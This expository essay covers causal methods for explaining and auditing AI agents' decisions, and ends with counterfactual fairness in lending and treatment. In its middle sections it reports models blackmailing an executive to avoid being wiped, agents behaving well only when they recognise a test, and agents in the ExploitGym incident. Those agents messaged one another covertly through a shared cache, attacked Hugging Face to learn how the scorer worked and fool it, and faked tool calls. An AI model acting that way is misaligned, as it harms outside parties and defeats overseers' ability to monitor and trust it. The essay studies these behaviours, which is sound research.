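Nashed, Goldman and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, model the calculation that produces the policy. Their agent is a planner. It knows the probability T of reaching each next state and the reward R for getting there, and it works out the value V of each state from

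V(s) = max_a Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

The agent calculates the expected value of each action and picks the action with the highest. Each step in this calculation is an equation, so the calculation is a structural causal model, with rewards and transition probabilities as causes and the chosen action as their effect. An analyst can change a reward, redo the calculation and see whether the action changes. A second, simpler graph lets the analyst test features of the state in the same way while holding the policy fixed.

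Nashed and colleagues use Halpern and Pearl's definition of a cause. Roughly, a variable is a cause of the action if changing it would change the action, either alone or combined with changes to other variables that make no difference by themselves. Each cause also gets a responsibility score, which is higher when more of the variable's possible values would change the action and lower when many other variables have to change first.

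In one example, a robot crosses a grid with four goals, repair spots and a risk of breaking down. At one junction it goes left. If each repair costs 1 point, the causes of that move are the rewards at goal 3 (responsibility 0.55) and goal 1 (0.30). If each repair earns 2 points instead, the robot still goes left, but the reward at goal 1 is no longer a cause, because the robot now plans to collect repairs over and over and will never reach goal 1. The state and the move are the same in both cases, but the change in causes alerts the designer to a badly specified objective.

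The same method can answer questions about the state. In another scenario, the robot can take only two more steps before it breaks down, and this limit has the highest responsibility, 0.85, for its decision to turn left. If it had headed directly for the nearest goal, it would have broken down on the way.

The method is exact only for problems with a finite number of steps, and even then it requires converting continuous rewards and probabilities into a limited set of values. It also searches through sets of variables, so it can't handle large problems without shortcuts such as sampling or keeping only the most influential variables. More fundamentally, the explanation describes the agent's own reasoning only if the agent actually does this calculation, which is true of a planner but not of a neural network trained by trial and error.

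### Simulating other traffic histories

Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2024) don't use a fixed causal graph in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*. They argue that in traffic, where many agents react to one another, a full structural causal model could become too large to handle and might need frequent rebuilding. Their method, CEMA, needs only a simulator that can continue a traffic scene in many plausible ways.

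Suppose an automated car changes lanes after another car cuts in front of it and slows down, and a passenger asks why. CEMA goes back to a moment before the lane change and simulates many continuations. The car changes lanes in some of them and stays in its lane in others. CEMA then produces two kinds of explanation:

- For the purpose, it averages each part of the reward, such as travel time, over the runs with the lane change and over the runs without it. The parts with the largest differences come first.
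- For the mechanism, it cuts the runs into time slices and trains a simple classifier, such as logistic regression, to predict the lane change from what the other cars did. The features that matter most to the classifier come first.

The passenger learns that the car changed lanes to arrive sooner and, after a follow-up question, that the other car was slower and braking. Gyevnar and colleagues report that CEMA's causes agreed with expert explanations in a range of simulated scenarios, even with many other vehicles present. The results also held when they varied the number of simulations and the accuracy of the simulator.

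CEMA's explanation by mechanism is a feature attribution computed over simulated histories instead of a single input, so it has some of the same problems. Because CEMA never sets another car's behaviour by hand, two cars ahead that usually brake together may both rank highly even if only one of them mattered. The simulations also draw new random events each time, so they show what tends to happen after such a moment, not what would have happened on this drive with the same random events. Working that out takes further assumptions, such as those in Gumbel-max models.

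### A good idea or the agent's reason

A model of the world can show what an action achieves without showing that the policy chose it for that reason. Suppose a faulty lending agent refuses everyone whose income is not a whole number, including the applicant with an income of 4.5. A model of the lending business would give the same explanation as before, that the loan would probably have lost money. That is true of the loan, but the agent refused because 4.5 is not a whole number.

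The inventors of action influence models raised this objection themselves in a follow-up paper, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They write that their equations model the environment and not the policy, so the explanations show "why an action would be a good idea", which may not be why the agent chose it.

They respond by adding a model of the policy, a small decision tree trained to copy the agent's choices, with at most as many leaves as there are actions. To explain an action, the program lists the conditions on the path to that action's leaf and keeps those that are also on the causal chain from the action to the reward. In one StarCraft II example, the path to building a supply depot has two conditions: the agent has 4 army units and 1 barracks. Barracks are not on the causal chain from supply depots to the reward, so the final explanation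 includes only the army units and the goal.

This connects the explanation to the agent's behaviour, but the filter weakens that connection. If the tree is an accurate copy, the number of barracks did influence the choice, yet the program removes it because it is irrelevant to what the depot achieves. Someone debugging an agent would want to see such a condition. For example, the faulty lending agent's problem is its rule about whole numbers, which the filter would remove from the explanation.

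To answer a "why not" question, the program moves a value just past a threshold in the decision tree, which is a copy of the agent's policy. In one state with 3 barracks, the agent builds a supply depot, but if the number of barracks were 1.99, the tree would choose to build barracks. Wachter and colleagues proposed this kind of counterfactual, which finds the smallest change that would alter the decision.

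The follow-up also adds "distal actions", which are later actions that the present one makes possible. A recurrent neural network predicts them from the sequence of states and actions so far. For example, the explanation for training marines now includes the attack this enables. This fills a gap in the earlier explanations, since an agent often builds something only because a later move requires it.

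Yu and colleagues answer the objection differently. They use the same causal model to train the agent and to explain it, and argue that this makes the explanations more faithful to the agent's intention. Agents trained this way performed about as well as agents trained with ordinary dense models. But the causal model only supplies simulated experience during training. The finished policy is a separate network that doesn't use the causal model to choose actions, and it may have learned something else from the same experience.

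Zhang and colleagues aim only for graphs that match the policy's behaviour over the games they collected, and they say they are not trying to recover the agent's internal reasoning. The objection is weakest against Nashed and colleagues' planner, because the calculation in the model is the one that selected the action. CEMA can come close to this if its simulator runs the car's real planner.

### Predicting the next action

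Researchers usually test whether an explanatory model is faithful to an agent by checking whether it can predict the agent's next action. An action influence model has no equation for the policy, so Madumal and colleagues predict actions indirectly. Each regression predicts the next value of a variable under one action. The program finds the largest gap between a predicted value and the current one, and predicts that the agent will take that regression's action. They reason that the agent will try to follow the best policy and will therefore take the action with the biggest impact.

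This assumes much of what the test should establish. If the agent plays well and the model correctly identifies which actions are effective, its predictions will often be right, whatever the agent's reasons. If the agent plays badly, the predictions may be wrong even if the model describes the game perfectly.

*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* compares the two approaches in six environments. The table shows the best of three kinds of regression for the action influence model, next to the small decision tree and a tree of unlimited size.

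| Environment | Action influence model | Small decision tree | Unlimited tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 86.0% | 96.8% | 97.1% |
| MountainCar | 69.7% | 88.7% | 86.8% |
| Taxi | 74.2% | 82.4% | 86.2% |
| LunarLander | 72.1% | 72.8% | 72.9% |
| BipedalWalker | 56.9% | 68.0% | 69.3% |
| StarCraft II | 94.7% | 97.4% | 86.0% |

The small tree predicts the agent's next action better than the causal model in all six environments, by 19 percentage points in MountainCar and by less than 1 in LunarLander. Yet the tree contains no information about what any action leads to. If next-action prediction were the right test of an explanation, the tree should replace the causal model. The comparison also lacks a simple baseline, such as always guessing the agent's most common action, so it is hard to tell how impressive 94.7% is in a game with four actions.

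Predicting an agent's actions is still worthwhile, because a model that often gets the next action wrong is a poor guide to the agent. The poor result for BipedalWalker is a fair reason to doubt the model there, and Madumal and colleagues attribute it to continuous actions, which their model cannot handle accurately. But a high prediction score can't distinguish between two agents that act alike for different reasons. The faulty lending agent and the sound one make identical decisions for applicants with incomes of 3.5 and 4.5, so any model that predicts one agent's decisions also predicts the other's.

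Defenders of explanation by effects can reply that a trained policy acts as it does because of the effects those actions had. Training rewarded refusals at low incomes when they avoided losses, so in that sense the purpose of the refusal is to avoid losses. I think this describes successful training correctly, but it explains how the policy came about without explaining what the network computes when an applicant arrives. If loans at an income of 4.5 became profitable, a planner with up-to-date figures would start lending at once, while the trained network would keep refusing until someone retrained it.

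## The case for intervening on the agent itself

Testing both lending agents on an applicant with an income of 5.5 would show which one is faulty. The sound agent would lend, because 5.5 is above its threshold, and the faulty one would refuse, because 5.5 is not a whole number.

An analyst can restore an artificial agent to the state it was in when it made a decision, change one thing and see whether the choice changes. This test works poorly on a human loan officer, who remembers the first application and may guess why someone is asking again. Proponents regard such tests as the best causal evidence about a decision, and would rather query the agent again than compute an attribution.

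Agents built on language models suit this approach well. The agent reads text, such as instructions, emails and its own search results, and usually writes out some reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it acts. Each new word depends only on the network's fixed weights, the text so far and a random draw. An analyst can therefore return the agent to an earlier state by restoring the text, although this doesn't reset its surroundings, which may include websites, databases and other agents. The analyst can change the text the agent reads, the reasoning it writes or the numbers inside the network.

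### Changing what the agent reads

If an agent reads an income, the analyst can type in a different number. A CV or a patient's account of their symptoms is harder to change. Suppose applicants write letters to the lending agent, and the refused applicant's letter mentions group 0 and an income of 4.5. Changing the group to 1 and keeping the income at 4.5 tests whether the agent reacts to the group label. But in the lending model, this applicant would have earned 6.5 as a member of group 1, so a letter with both changes tests whether group affected the decision by any route.

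A language model asked to "rewrite the letter for group 1" could produce either version. It might also make the letter more fluent, which could affect the decision. If the decision changed, the analyst wouldn't know which edit caused it, so texts edited this way are a poor standard for judging explanations. Generating these texts is also one of the explanation methods that researchers want to evaluate, and using them as the standard would mean judging that method against its own output.

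Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, find a similar fault in texts edited by people. An earlier benchmark, CEBaB, paired short restaurant reviews with versions that annotators had rewritten to change one of four concepts. Those rewrites are an annotator's idea of what would have been different, so the effects measured from them are only approximations. LIBERTy instead generates every text from a structural causal model that its designers wrote themselves:

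1. The designers draw a causal graph over concepts, such as those that matter in a CV, and write its equations.
2. A program draws the noise and computes the concepts. It also draws a template based on real text and a persona for the author, which count as noise too.
3. A language model turns all this into a text. It works at temperature zero, which removes the randomness from its choice of words.
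4. For the counterfactual, the program changes one concept and recomputes the rest with the same noise. The language model then writes the new text.

The model under study reads both texts. If x is the original, x′ the counterfactual and f the model's predicted probabilities, the reference effect for this case is

f(x′) − f(x).

An explanation method passes if its scores match such effects. Many methods give scores on an arbitrary scale, so Toker and colleagues also measure whether the scores rank the effects correctly. Suppose adding experience to a CV raises the chance of an interview by 0.30 and adding a certificate raises it by 0.05. A method that scores them 12 and 3 ranks them correctly, even though neither score is a probability. This measure, order-faithfulness, is the proportion of such comparisons in which the difference between the scores has the same sign as the difference between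 the effects.

The benchmark covers disease detection, CV screening and the prediction of workplace violence. Toker and colleagues used it to test explanations of five models. Matching methods, which look for similar texts that differ in the concept and compare the model's predictions for them, did best. They worked best when they measured similarity with a model trained on the same dataset, but they still left a lot of room for improvement.

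In the reruns, some large language models, including GPT-4o, barely reacted to changes in demographic concepts, possibly because their developers had trained them not to. This is good evidence of how the models treat these texts, but weaker evidence of how they treat real CVs, which people write for themselves and which may signal group membership in ways the designers' equations leave out.

LIBERTy also shows that rerunning an agent sometimes still requires a causal model of the world. Changing a number in the input doesn't require one, but changing a person's gender or experience means deciding what else would have been different.

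### Resampling the reasoning

An agent's written reasoning often includes a motive, but that motive may not have caused the action. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) tested one such motive in a scenario adapted from work by Lynch and colleagues. A language model acts as Alex, an assistant with access to a company's email. The emails show that the company will wipe Alex at 5pm and that the executive in charge of the wipe is having an affair. Some models respond by threatening to expose him. Their reasoning may include sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which seem to give self-preservation as the motive.

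Macar and colleagues collected 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail from each of four openly available reasoning models. For each sentence, they cut the reasoning off just before it and let the model continue from there 100 times. Another language model sorted the outcomes into six categories, from acceptance of the shutdown to explicit blackmail. The importance of a sentence is how far the outcomes shift when the model writes something with a different meaning in its place. The measure of that shift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outcome probabilities p without the sentence and q with it,

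D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) log [p(a) / q(a)],

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes a. It is zero when the two distributions are the same.

This measure, from the earlier paper *Thought Anchors*, can understate a sentence's importance because the model may express the same idea later after the sentence is removed. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the rest of the reasoning. They define a sentence's resilience as the number of attempts this takes, and they recomputed the sentence's importance using only the runs where the idea never came back.

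Statements about self-preservation had the lowest resilience in all four models, disappearing after about one to four attempts to remove them. Removing them changed the outcomes only slightly, with a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003. With natural logarithms and two equally likely outcomes, that is a change of 2 to 4 percentage points. Sentences that stated a plan, such as one proposing an email about the affair, had a larger effect.

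The result for plans is not very surprising, since a model that writes a sentence proposing blackmail is already close to committing it. The simpler measure also gave all types of sentence roughly equal importance, so the contrast between plans and self-preservation depends on the stricter measure. But sentences about self-preservation sound most like a reason for what the model did, and they had almost no effect on it, which is a useful warning against inferring motives from a transcript.

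The threat of being wiped may still have made a difference, because deleting the sentence leaves the emails about the wipe in place, along with an instruction to consider what the situation means for the agent's ability to pursue its goals. To test the threat's effect, one would have to remove it from the emails and run the agent again. Macar and colleagues call their result a null finding and note that what happens inside a network may not match what it writes.

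Chance is another difficulty, because the same prompt can lead to blackmail in one run and a polite appeal in the next. If the blackmail rate is near 50%, 100 runs give a standard error of 5 percentage points, and the difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 7. Reducing the latter to 1 point takes about 5,000 runs for each rate. An average over many sentences is more precise, but a small effect of one particular sentence will usually be indistinguishable from chance variation. Like CEMA's simulated traffic, reruns also show only what tends to happen after a change, not what the agent would have done in the original run with the same random draws.

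### Unnatural edits

An analyst could write their own sentence into the agent's reasoning instead of resampling. But the agent might never have written that sentence, so its reaction may reveal little about how it normally decides.

Macar and colleagues compared two ways of adding sentences to a model's reasoning that might discourage blackmail or whistleblowing, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. In the first, they inserted sentences that were handwritten or taken from another model or from the same model in a different context. In the second, they let the model continue its own reasoning many times and picked continuations with the intended meaning. The inserted sentences changed the final outcomes very little, while the selected continuations had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the behaviour.

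| Source of the inserted sentence (blackmail) | No effect on nearby text | Acknowledged only | Changed the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 10.7% | 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 9.7% | 64.2% |
| Same model, different context | 27.6% | 10.3% | 62.0% |
| Resampled in context | 11.4% | 21.1% | 67.4% |

The four types of sentence changed the plan almost equally often in the text right around the insertion. Large differences appeared only in the final decision, which suggests that the models often reacted to a sentence they hadn't written and then returned to their original plan. Researchers who used only handwritten edits could therefore wrongly conclude that an agent's reasoning doesn't affect its decisions.

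Resampling solves this problem only for thoughts the agent would normally produce. If a model never produces a sentence expressing doubt at a given point in its reasoning, the analyst has none to select and must again write one by hand.

### Activation patching and steering

Some influences on an agent's decision never appear in the text. To find them, researchers intervene on a network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. In activation patching, they save an activation from one run, copy it into another and see whether the output changes.

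Suppose the faulty lending agent is a small network with two internal numbers. The number h is 1 if income is at least 5, the number g is 1 if income is a whole number, and the agent lends only if both are 1. For an income of 6, both are 1 and the agent lends. For 5.5, h is 1 and g is 0, so it refuses. If we copy g from the first run into the second, the agent lends at 5.5, while copying h changes nothing, so the refusal came from g.

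For the applicant with an income of 4.5, both numbers are 0. Copying either one alone does not change the refusal, but copying both produces a loan. An analyst who copied one number at a time would wrongly conclude that neither affected the decision.

Steering is a related technique that shifts an agent's activations in a chosen direction throughout a run. Developers can use it to test whether an agent behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested. They record the activations on obvious tests and on ordinary prompts, then subtract the difference between the two averages while the agent works. If misconduct becomes more common, the agent may have been behaving well because it recognised the test. The experiment needs a control, such as a random shift of the same size, because disturbing a network can make it behave worse for reasons unrelated to recognising tests.

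Even a clean result can fit several explanations. If every income the analyst tried was a multiple of 0.5, then "g detects whole numbers" and "g detects incomes that don't end in .5" predict the same result for every patch. An income of 5.25 would separate them, since g would be 0 under the first explanation and 1 under the second. More varied tests rule out more explanations, and two explanations that agree on every possible test also agree on everything the agent will do. But nobody runs every possible test, and safety often depends on how the agent behaves in untested situations.

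Macar and colleagues adapted patching to written reasoning. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. For 40 questions, the hint made the hinted answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each of these, they chose a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied its first sentences into a prompt without the hint, ran the model 100 times, and repeated this with progressively more sentences.

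The model gave the hinted answer more often as more of the reasoning was copied, and the rise was usually gradual. The hint had influenced many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider, so the deception was not confined to any one sentence. The word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint.

They found a similar pattern when a small model, Qwen3-8B, screened CVs that differed only in the candidate's name and email address. The reasoning almost never mentions gender or ethnicity in such cases. Yet across eight CVs, the sentences that appeared in the reasoning statistically accounted for an average of 77.5% of the difference in decisions between Black women and White men. That figure comes from a regression, so it is weaker evidence than the transplants.

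### Tracing a failure to one step

An agent that works for hours may take hundreds of steps, and when something goes wrong, its developers want to know which step caused it. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, built a benchmark for this from more than 1,300 records of agents at work. In a typical case, an agent reads tool output containing a planted instruction, takes an intermediate step and then does something unsafe. The attribution method being tested has to rank the earlier parts of the record by how much they contributed to the unsafe action. The correct answer here is the planted instruction, which the benchmark labels as the root cause.

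Those labels rest on judgement, since a language model helped to write them and people checked them. One of the two reference methods intervenes on the record by removing one part at a time and measuring the effect. If its result disagrees with the labels, the benchmark counts the result as wrong. That is sometimes fair, as when the planted instruction appears in two emails and removing either one changes nothing, but a human reader would still identify the instruction as the cause. In other cases, the annotators may have picked the most suspicious passage when the agent was reacting to something else.

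In *DCFA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) look for the "decisive error" when several agents fail at a joint task. They define it as the earliest action whose correction would have reversed the failure. Testing whether an action fits this definition requires going back to that step, correcting it and letting the agents continue. Because outcomes vary by chance, one would have to do this many times and compare the success rate with that of reruns from the same point without the correction.

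DCFA instead uses what Wang and colleagues call "LLM-mediated approximate interventions". A language model lists the suspicious steps and links an earlier step to a later one if it judges the earlier step both necessary and sufficient for the later one. The program chooses a likely source of the failure from this graph, then searches the nearby steps. To test step i, it combines corrected versions of every step up to i with the original steps from i + 1 onwards and estimates the outcome.

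That splice is the method's weak point, because the agents wrote the later steps in response to the uncorrected earlier steps and would probably have written something else after a real correction. The method also needs the correct final answer, which is available for a benchmark but often not for a real failure.

A guess that takes little compute is still useful. On Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs, earlier methods named the right step about 15% of the time on average for records of 10 steps, and almost never as records approached 100 steps. Wang and colleagues report improvements of up to 8.27% over the best earlier methods. With accuracy this low, the output is better treated as a list of steps to rerun than as a finding about what went wrong.

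### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran its agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but the agents found they could leave messages for one another in the cache of a shared software repository. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

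METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than to steal the answers. Two staff members and a contractor from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, spent six days at OpenAI studying the incident. They found that the agents had already worked out how to compute the flags, but believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw. OpenAI had not implemented any such check, so the agents could have passed just by submitting the flags.

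This account of motive rests on reading transcripts. The investigators had about 1,300 of them, most of them extremely long, and they left most of the reading to AI agents. For 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour, an AI agent tagged every reason it found in their reasoning:

| Stated reason for joining (agents could have several) | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
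| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Assignment by another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main reason for about 60 of the 100, and solutions or records were the main reason for about 30. METR had no time to check the tags carefully and says the two motives were often hard to separate. In about 7% of the transcripts, the agents had also faked tool calls, though the fakes the investigators found were small and obvious tests.

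About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had deactivated after the incident, so METR could not rerun it. The investigators had access to GPT-5.6 Sol, which the other agents ran on, and used it to analyse the transcripts.

The transcripts are good evidence of what the agents did, in what order and what they wrote about it. For example, many agents acknowledged that Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task and carried on anyway. The transcripts don't establish that the agents would have left Hugging Face alone if they had known how the scorer worked. Anyone with access to the model could test that by adding a sentence about the scoring to the instructions. The transcripts also don't establish METR's view that impossible tasks contributed to the attack. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of the targets can't be exploited through the specified flaw, and the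 agents that started looking for ways to cheat mostly had such tasks. Rerunning the evaluation with only solvable tasks would show how much the impossible ones mattered.

The blackmail experiment is a reason not to take the agents' stated motives on trust, but the scorer motive has more support than Alex's remarks about survival. That motive shaped days of work, including attempts to build easier targets and falsify transcripts, which would make little sense if the agents only wanted the flags. One coordinating agent also seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face once the others found no connection to the test, but its transcript ends shortly afterwards, so the agent may have run out of budget.

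METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved in such incidents and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Even with that access, investigators could not repeat this incident by restoring one agent's text alone. They would also have to rebuild the message board, the software repository and a stand-in for Hugging Face, and check that the agents treated the stand-in like the real thing.

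## The case for counterfactual fairness in repeated decisions

In *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel* (1996), a US federal appeals court said the central question in a discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race, age or sex and everything else had been the same. An analyst who reruns an agent with one thing changed is asking much the same question.

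Supporters of counterfactual fairness want an automated agent to make the same decision about a person as it would have made if that person had belonged to a different protected group, such as another race or sex. Group statistics can't establish whether an agent meets this standard, because it applies to each individual. Checking it takes a causal model, because it depends on what would have happened in a situation that never occurred.

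### Why equal rates do not answer the question

Many fairness criteria compare rates between groups. Demographic parity requires an agent to favour the same share of each group. Equal opportunity requires this only among qualified people, such as borrowers who would repay.

The lending agent fails demographic parity because it lends to 30% of group 0 and 70% of group 1. A lender could equalize the rates with a perverse rule that grants loans to members of group 1 with incomes of at least 6 and members of group 0 with incomes below 4. Half of each group would then get a loan, but every applicant would have received the opposite decision if they had belonged to the other group.

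Milder versions of this are plausible, though no real lender would do it. In their paper on distribution mapping, Zhang and colleagues describe a university that admits equal shares of men and women but picks only women who faced few barriers at school. This policy satisfies demographic parity, although it rejects some women who would have got in as men. Equal opportunity has the same weakness, because the university could satisfy it and still favour qualified women who faced few barriers over equally qualified women who faced many.

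Unequal rates don't show that group affects decisions either. In the variant where neighbourhood determines both group and income, the rates are still 30% and 70%, but group has no effect on anyone's decision.

### Counterfactual fairness for one decision

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, turned the court's question into an equation. A policy is counterfactually fair to a person with group z and features x if

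P(A_{Z←z′}(U) = a | X = x, Z = z) = P(A_{Z←z}(U) = a | X = x, Z = z)

for every action a and every other group z′. U is the person's noise, and A_{Z←z′}(U) is the action the agent would take if someone set the person's group to z′ by hand. Both sides use the same observed facts, so the equation compares a person with their own counterfactual twin and not with other people.

The refused applicant has U = 0.5 and an income of 4.5. The twin in group 1 has an income of 6.5 and gets the loan, so the agent is unfair to this applicant even though it never reads group.

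That verdict depends on what "everything else" means. Counterfactual fairness holds the noise fixed and lets income change. On a narrower reading, income would also stay at 4.5, and the agent would pass. Wang and colleagues, who studied the PowerED agent, use the wider reading because the narrower one would miss the effect of under-reported pain.

A policy can use group membership and still pass the test. Suppose the agent lends to members of group 0 with incomes of at least 4 and to members of group 1 with incomes of at least 6. Both thresholds correspond to U ≥ 0, so everyone gets the same decision as their twin. Hiding the sensitive attribute from the agent is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for passing the test.

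### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

*Fairness in Decision-Making* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2018) divides the gap between two groups' rates into three effects. For the lending agent, the calculation starts with the actual members of group 0 and their loan rate of 30%.

1. Tell the agent that these people belong to group 1, but leave their incomes alone. The change in their loan rate is the direct effect.
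2. Now also give them the incomes they would have had in group 1. The further change is the indirect effect.
3. Compare the result with the actual loan rate of group 1. Any remaining difference is the spurious effect, which comes from common causes of group and income.

The three always add up to the whole gap. (Zhang and Bareinboim define the last two in the reverse direction, so their formula subtracts them.) Three lenders with the same gap of 40 percentage points can have quite different effects:

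| Lender | Direct | Indirect | Spurious | Counterfactually fair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income is 5 + U in both groups, but the agent requires 6 from group 0 and 4 from group 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | No |
| The original agent, where group affects income | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | No |
| The original agent, where neighbourhood determines group and income | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | Yes |

Counterfactual fairness rules out the first two lenders and allows the last. It limits only the combined effect of group membership on each person, so it allows direct and indirect effects that cancel out, as they do with the thresholds of 4 and 6.

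### The lending agent over two decisions

When an agent decides repeatedly, its earlier decisions can widen the gap. The applicant who was refused a loan at an income of 4.5 still has 4.5 the next time, while the loan given to the twin raises the twin's income from 6.5 to 7.5.

| | First income | First decision | Second income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant in group 0 | 4.5 | Refusal | 4.5 |
| Twin in group 1 | 6.5 | Loan | 7.5 |
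| Twin in group 1, with the first refusal held fixed | 6.5 | Refusal | 6.5 |

The gap grows from 2 to 3, and the agent caused the extra 1.

Wang and colleagues extended counterfactual fairness to sequences like this one. Their definition starts from a person's history h_t, which contains their sensitive attribute, their states up to time t, and the earlier actions and rewards. A decision rule is counterfactually fair at time t if

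P(A_t^{Z←z′}(Ū_t(h_t)) = a) = P(A_t^{Z←z}(Ū_t(h_t)) = a)

for every action a and every other attribute value z′. Ū_t(h_t) is all the noise so far, inferred from the history. To find the left-hand side, one changes the attribute and recomputes the person's states from the beginning, but keeps every past action as it actually was.

At the second decision, the definition therefore compares incomes of 4.5 and 6.5. The original agent would refuse the applicant again and lend to the twin, so it is unfair at both decisions. But the definition counts only 2 of the 3 units in the gap, because it leaves out the damage from the first refusal.

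This omission can change whether a decision counts as fair. Suppose a new lender takes over after the first decision and averages each applicant's income with their twin's, holding the first decision fixed. It lends if the average is at least 5. Another applicant from group 0 has U = −0.5 and an income of 3.5, and the old agent refused them. With that refusal held fixed, the twin's income is 5.5 and the average is 4.5, so the new lender refuses too. This is fair under the definition, because a member of group 1 with the same noise and the same past refusal would also be refused.

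However, the old agent would have lent to that twin, which would have raised their income from 5.5 to 6.5. The average for someone with that history is 5.5, and the new lender would also lend. The applicant is refused twice, while the twin would have received two loans, but only the first refusal counts as unfair.

Wang and colleagues hold past actions fixed because nobody can undo them, and because the verdict on a new policy would otherwise depend on what the previous one did. They also give a stricter definition, under which the decision must stay the same whatever the past actions had been. That would protect the second applicant, but the lender could no longer consider whether an earlier loan had raised someone's income, and the best achievable reward would be lower.

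The difference disappears if the earlier decision was fair. Suppose the lender uses the averaging rule from the start. The refused applicant and their twin have first incomes of 4.5 and 6.5, which average 5.5, so both would get a loan. Their next incomes are 5.5 and 7.5, so the gap stays at 2. Holding the first decision fixed changes nothing, because the twin would have received the same one. The same reasoning applies to longer sequences of decisions, though if the policy chooses at random, the twin must also get the same random draws.

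### Repairing the data

Wang and colleagues use a five-step method that changes the agent's training data, but not its learning algorithm, to produce a fair policy.

1. Fit a model of the world. A neural network learns from past records to predict the next state and reward from the present state, the action and the sensitive attribute.
2. Estimate each person's first state under every attribute value. The program subtracts the average for the person's own group and adds the average for the other. For the refused applicant, the estimate is 4.5 − 4 + 6 = 6.5.
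3. Carry the estimates forward. At each later time, the program finds how far the person's real state was from the model's prediction and adds that difference to the prediction for the twin:

   ŝ_t(z′) = s_t − μ̂(s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, z) + μ̂(ŝ_{t−1}(z′), a_{t−1}, z′),

   where μ̂ is the predicted next state. After the first refusal, this gives 4.5 − 4.5 + 6.5 = 6.5.
4. Join the estimates. The applicant's state becomes the pair (4.5, 6.5). The program replaces each reward with an average of the estimated rewards under each attribute value, weighted by the size of the groups.
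5. Train a policy on the joined data with any standard algorithm for learning from records.

The twin also has the pair (4.5, 6.5), because changing a person's group changes only which of the two numbers is real. Any policy that uses only the pair therefore treats the person and the twin alike, including the rule that lends when the average is at least 5. Wang and colleagues prove this in general. They also prove that if the environment's rules stay the same over time, the best policy of this kind needs only the latest joined state, so standard algorithms work without changes. Averaging the rewards makes the highest return across the whole population the policy's objective, though fairness doesn't require it.

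Step 3 must process the weeks in order, because each estimate uses the twin's previous state. Methods that correct each week's data separately miss the influence of group membership through earlier weeks. The deployed agent must also store its latest estimates, and it needs each person's group to cancel the effect of group membership.

The repair usually reduces the agent's reward. In the lending example, the average of the two incomes is 5 + U, so half of each group now gets a first loan. The 20% of group 0 with incomes between 4 and 5 gain a loan, and the 20% of group 1 with incomes between 5 and 6 lose one. If loans to people with incomes under 5 lose money on average, the lender earns less, so an agent trained only for profit would learn the unfair rule. Everitt and colleagues generalised this link between profit and unfairness in a theorem about response incentives.

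In practice the estimates contain errors, so the policy is only approximately fair. Wang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, its action probabilities under two attribute values differ by at most

2^(α+1) ξ^α + 2^α (Lε)^α.

ε is the largest error in the estimated states and rewards, and ξ limits the error in the agent's estimates of how good each action is. L limits how quickly the features behind those estimates change with the state, and α is larger when the agent rarely faces a near tie between its best actions. The bound goes to zero as the errors do. It assumes a fixed ceiling on ε, which Zhang and colleagues consider restrictive because errors can build up over time.

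### Simulations and the PowerED data

Wang and colleagues measure unfairness as the share of decisions that would have changed if the person's sensitive attribute had been different, so zero is perfectly fair. They compare their method with a policy that uses the attribute, one that leaves it out and one that chooses at random.

The simulated training records came from a biased earlier policy, which gave the treatment to about 20% of one group and 80% of the other. The repaired policy was fairer than both the policy that used the attribute and the one that left it out, and its unfairness fell as the number of people in the records rose from 100 to 2,000. When the attribute had a stronger influence on people's states, the other two policies became more unfair, while the repaired policy's unfairness changed little. The policy that used the attribute earned the most reward, and Wang and colleagues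 suggest mixing it with the repaired policy as a compromise between reward and fairness.

They then applied the method to the 207 PowerED patients. The reward each week is 7 minus the patient's medication risk score.

| Attribute | Unfairness, attribute used | Unfairness, attribute left out | Unfairness, repaired | Return, attribute used | Return, random | Return, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
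| Education | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 57.09 | 56.61 | 57.05 |
| Age | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 57.29 | 56.66 | 57.11 |
| Sex | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 57.20 | 56.53 | 56.95 |
| Ethnicity | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 56.87 | 56.54 | 56.93 |

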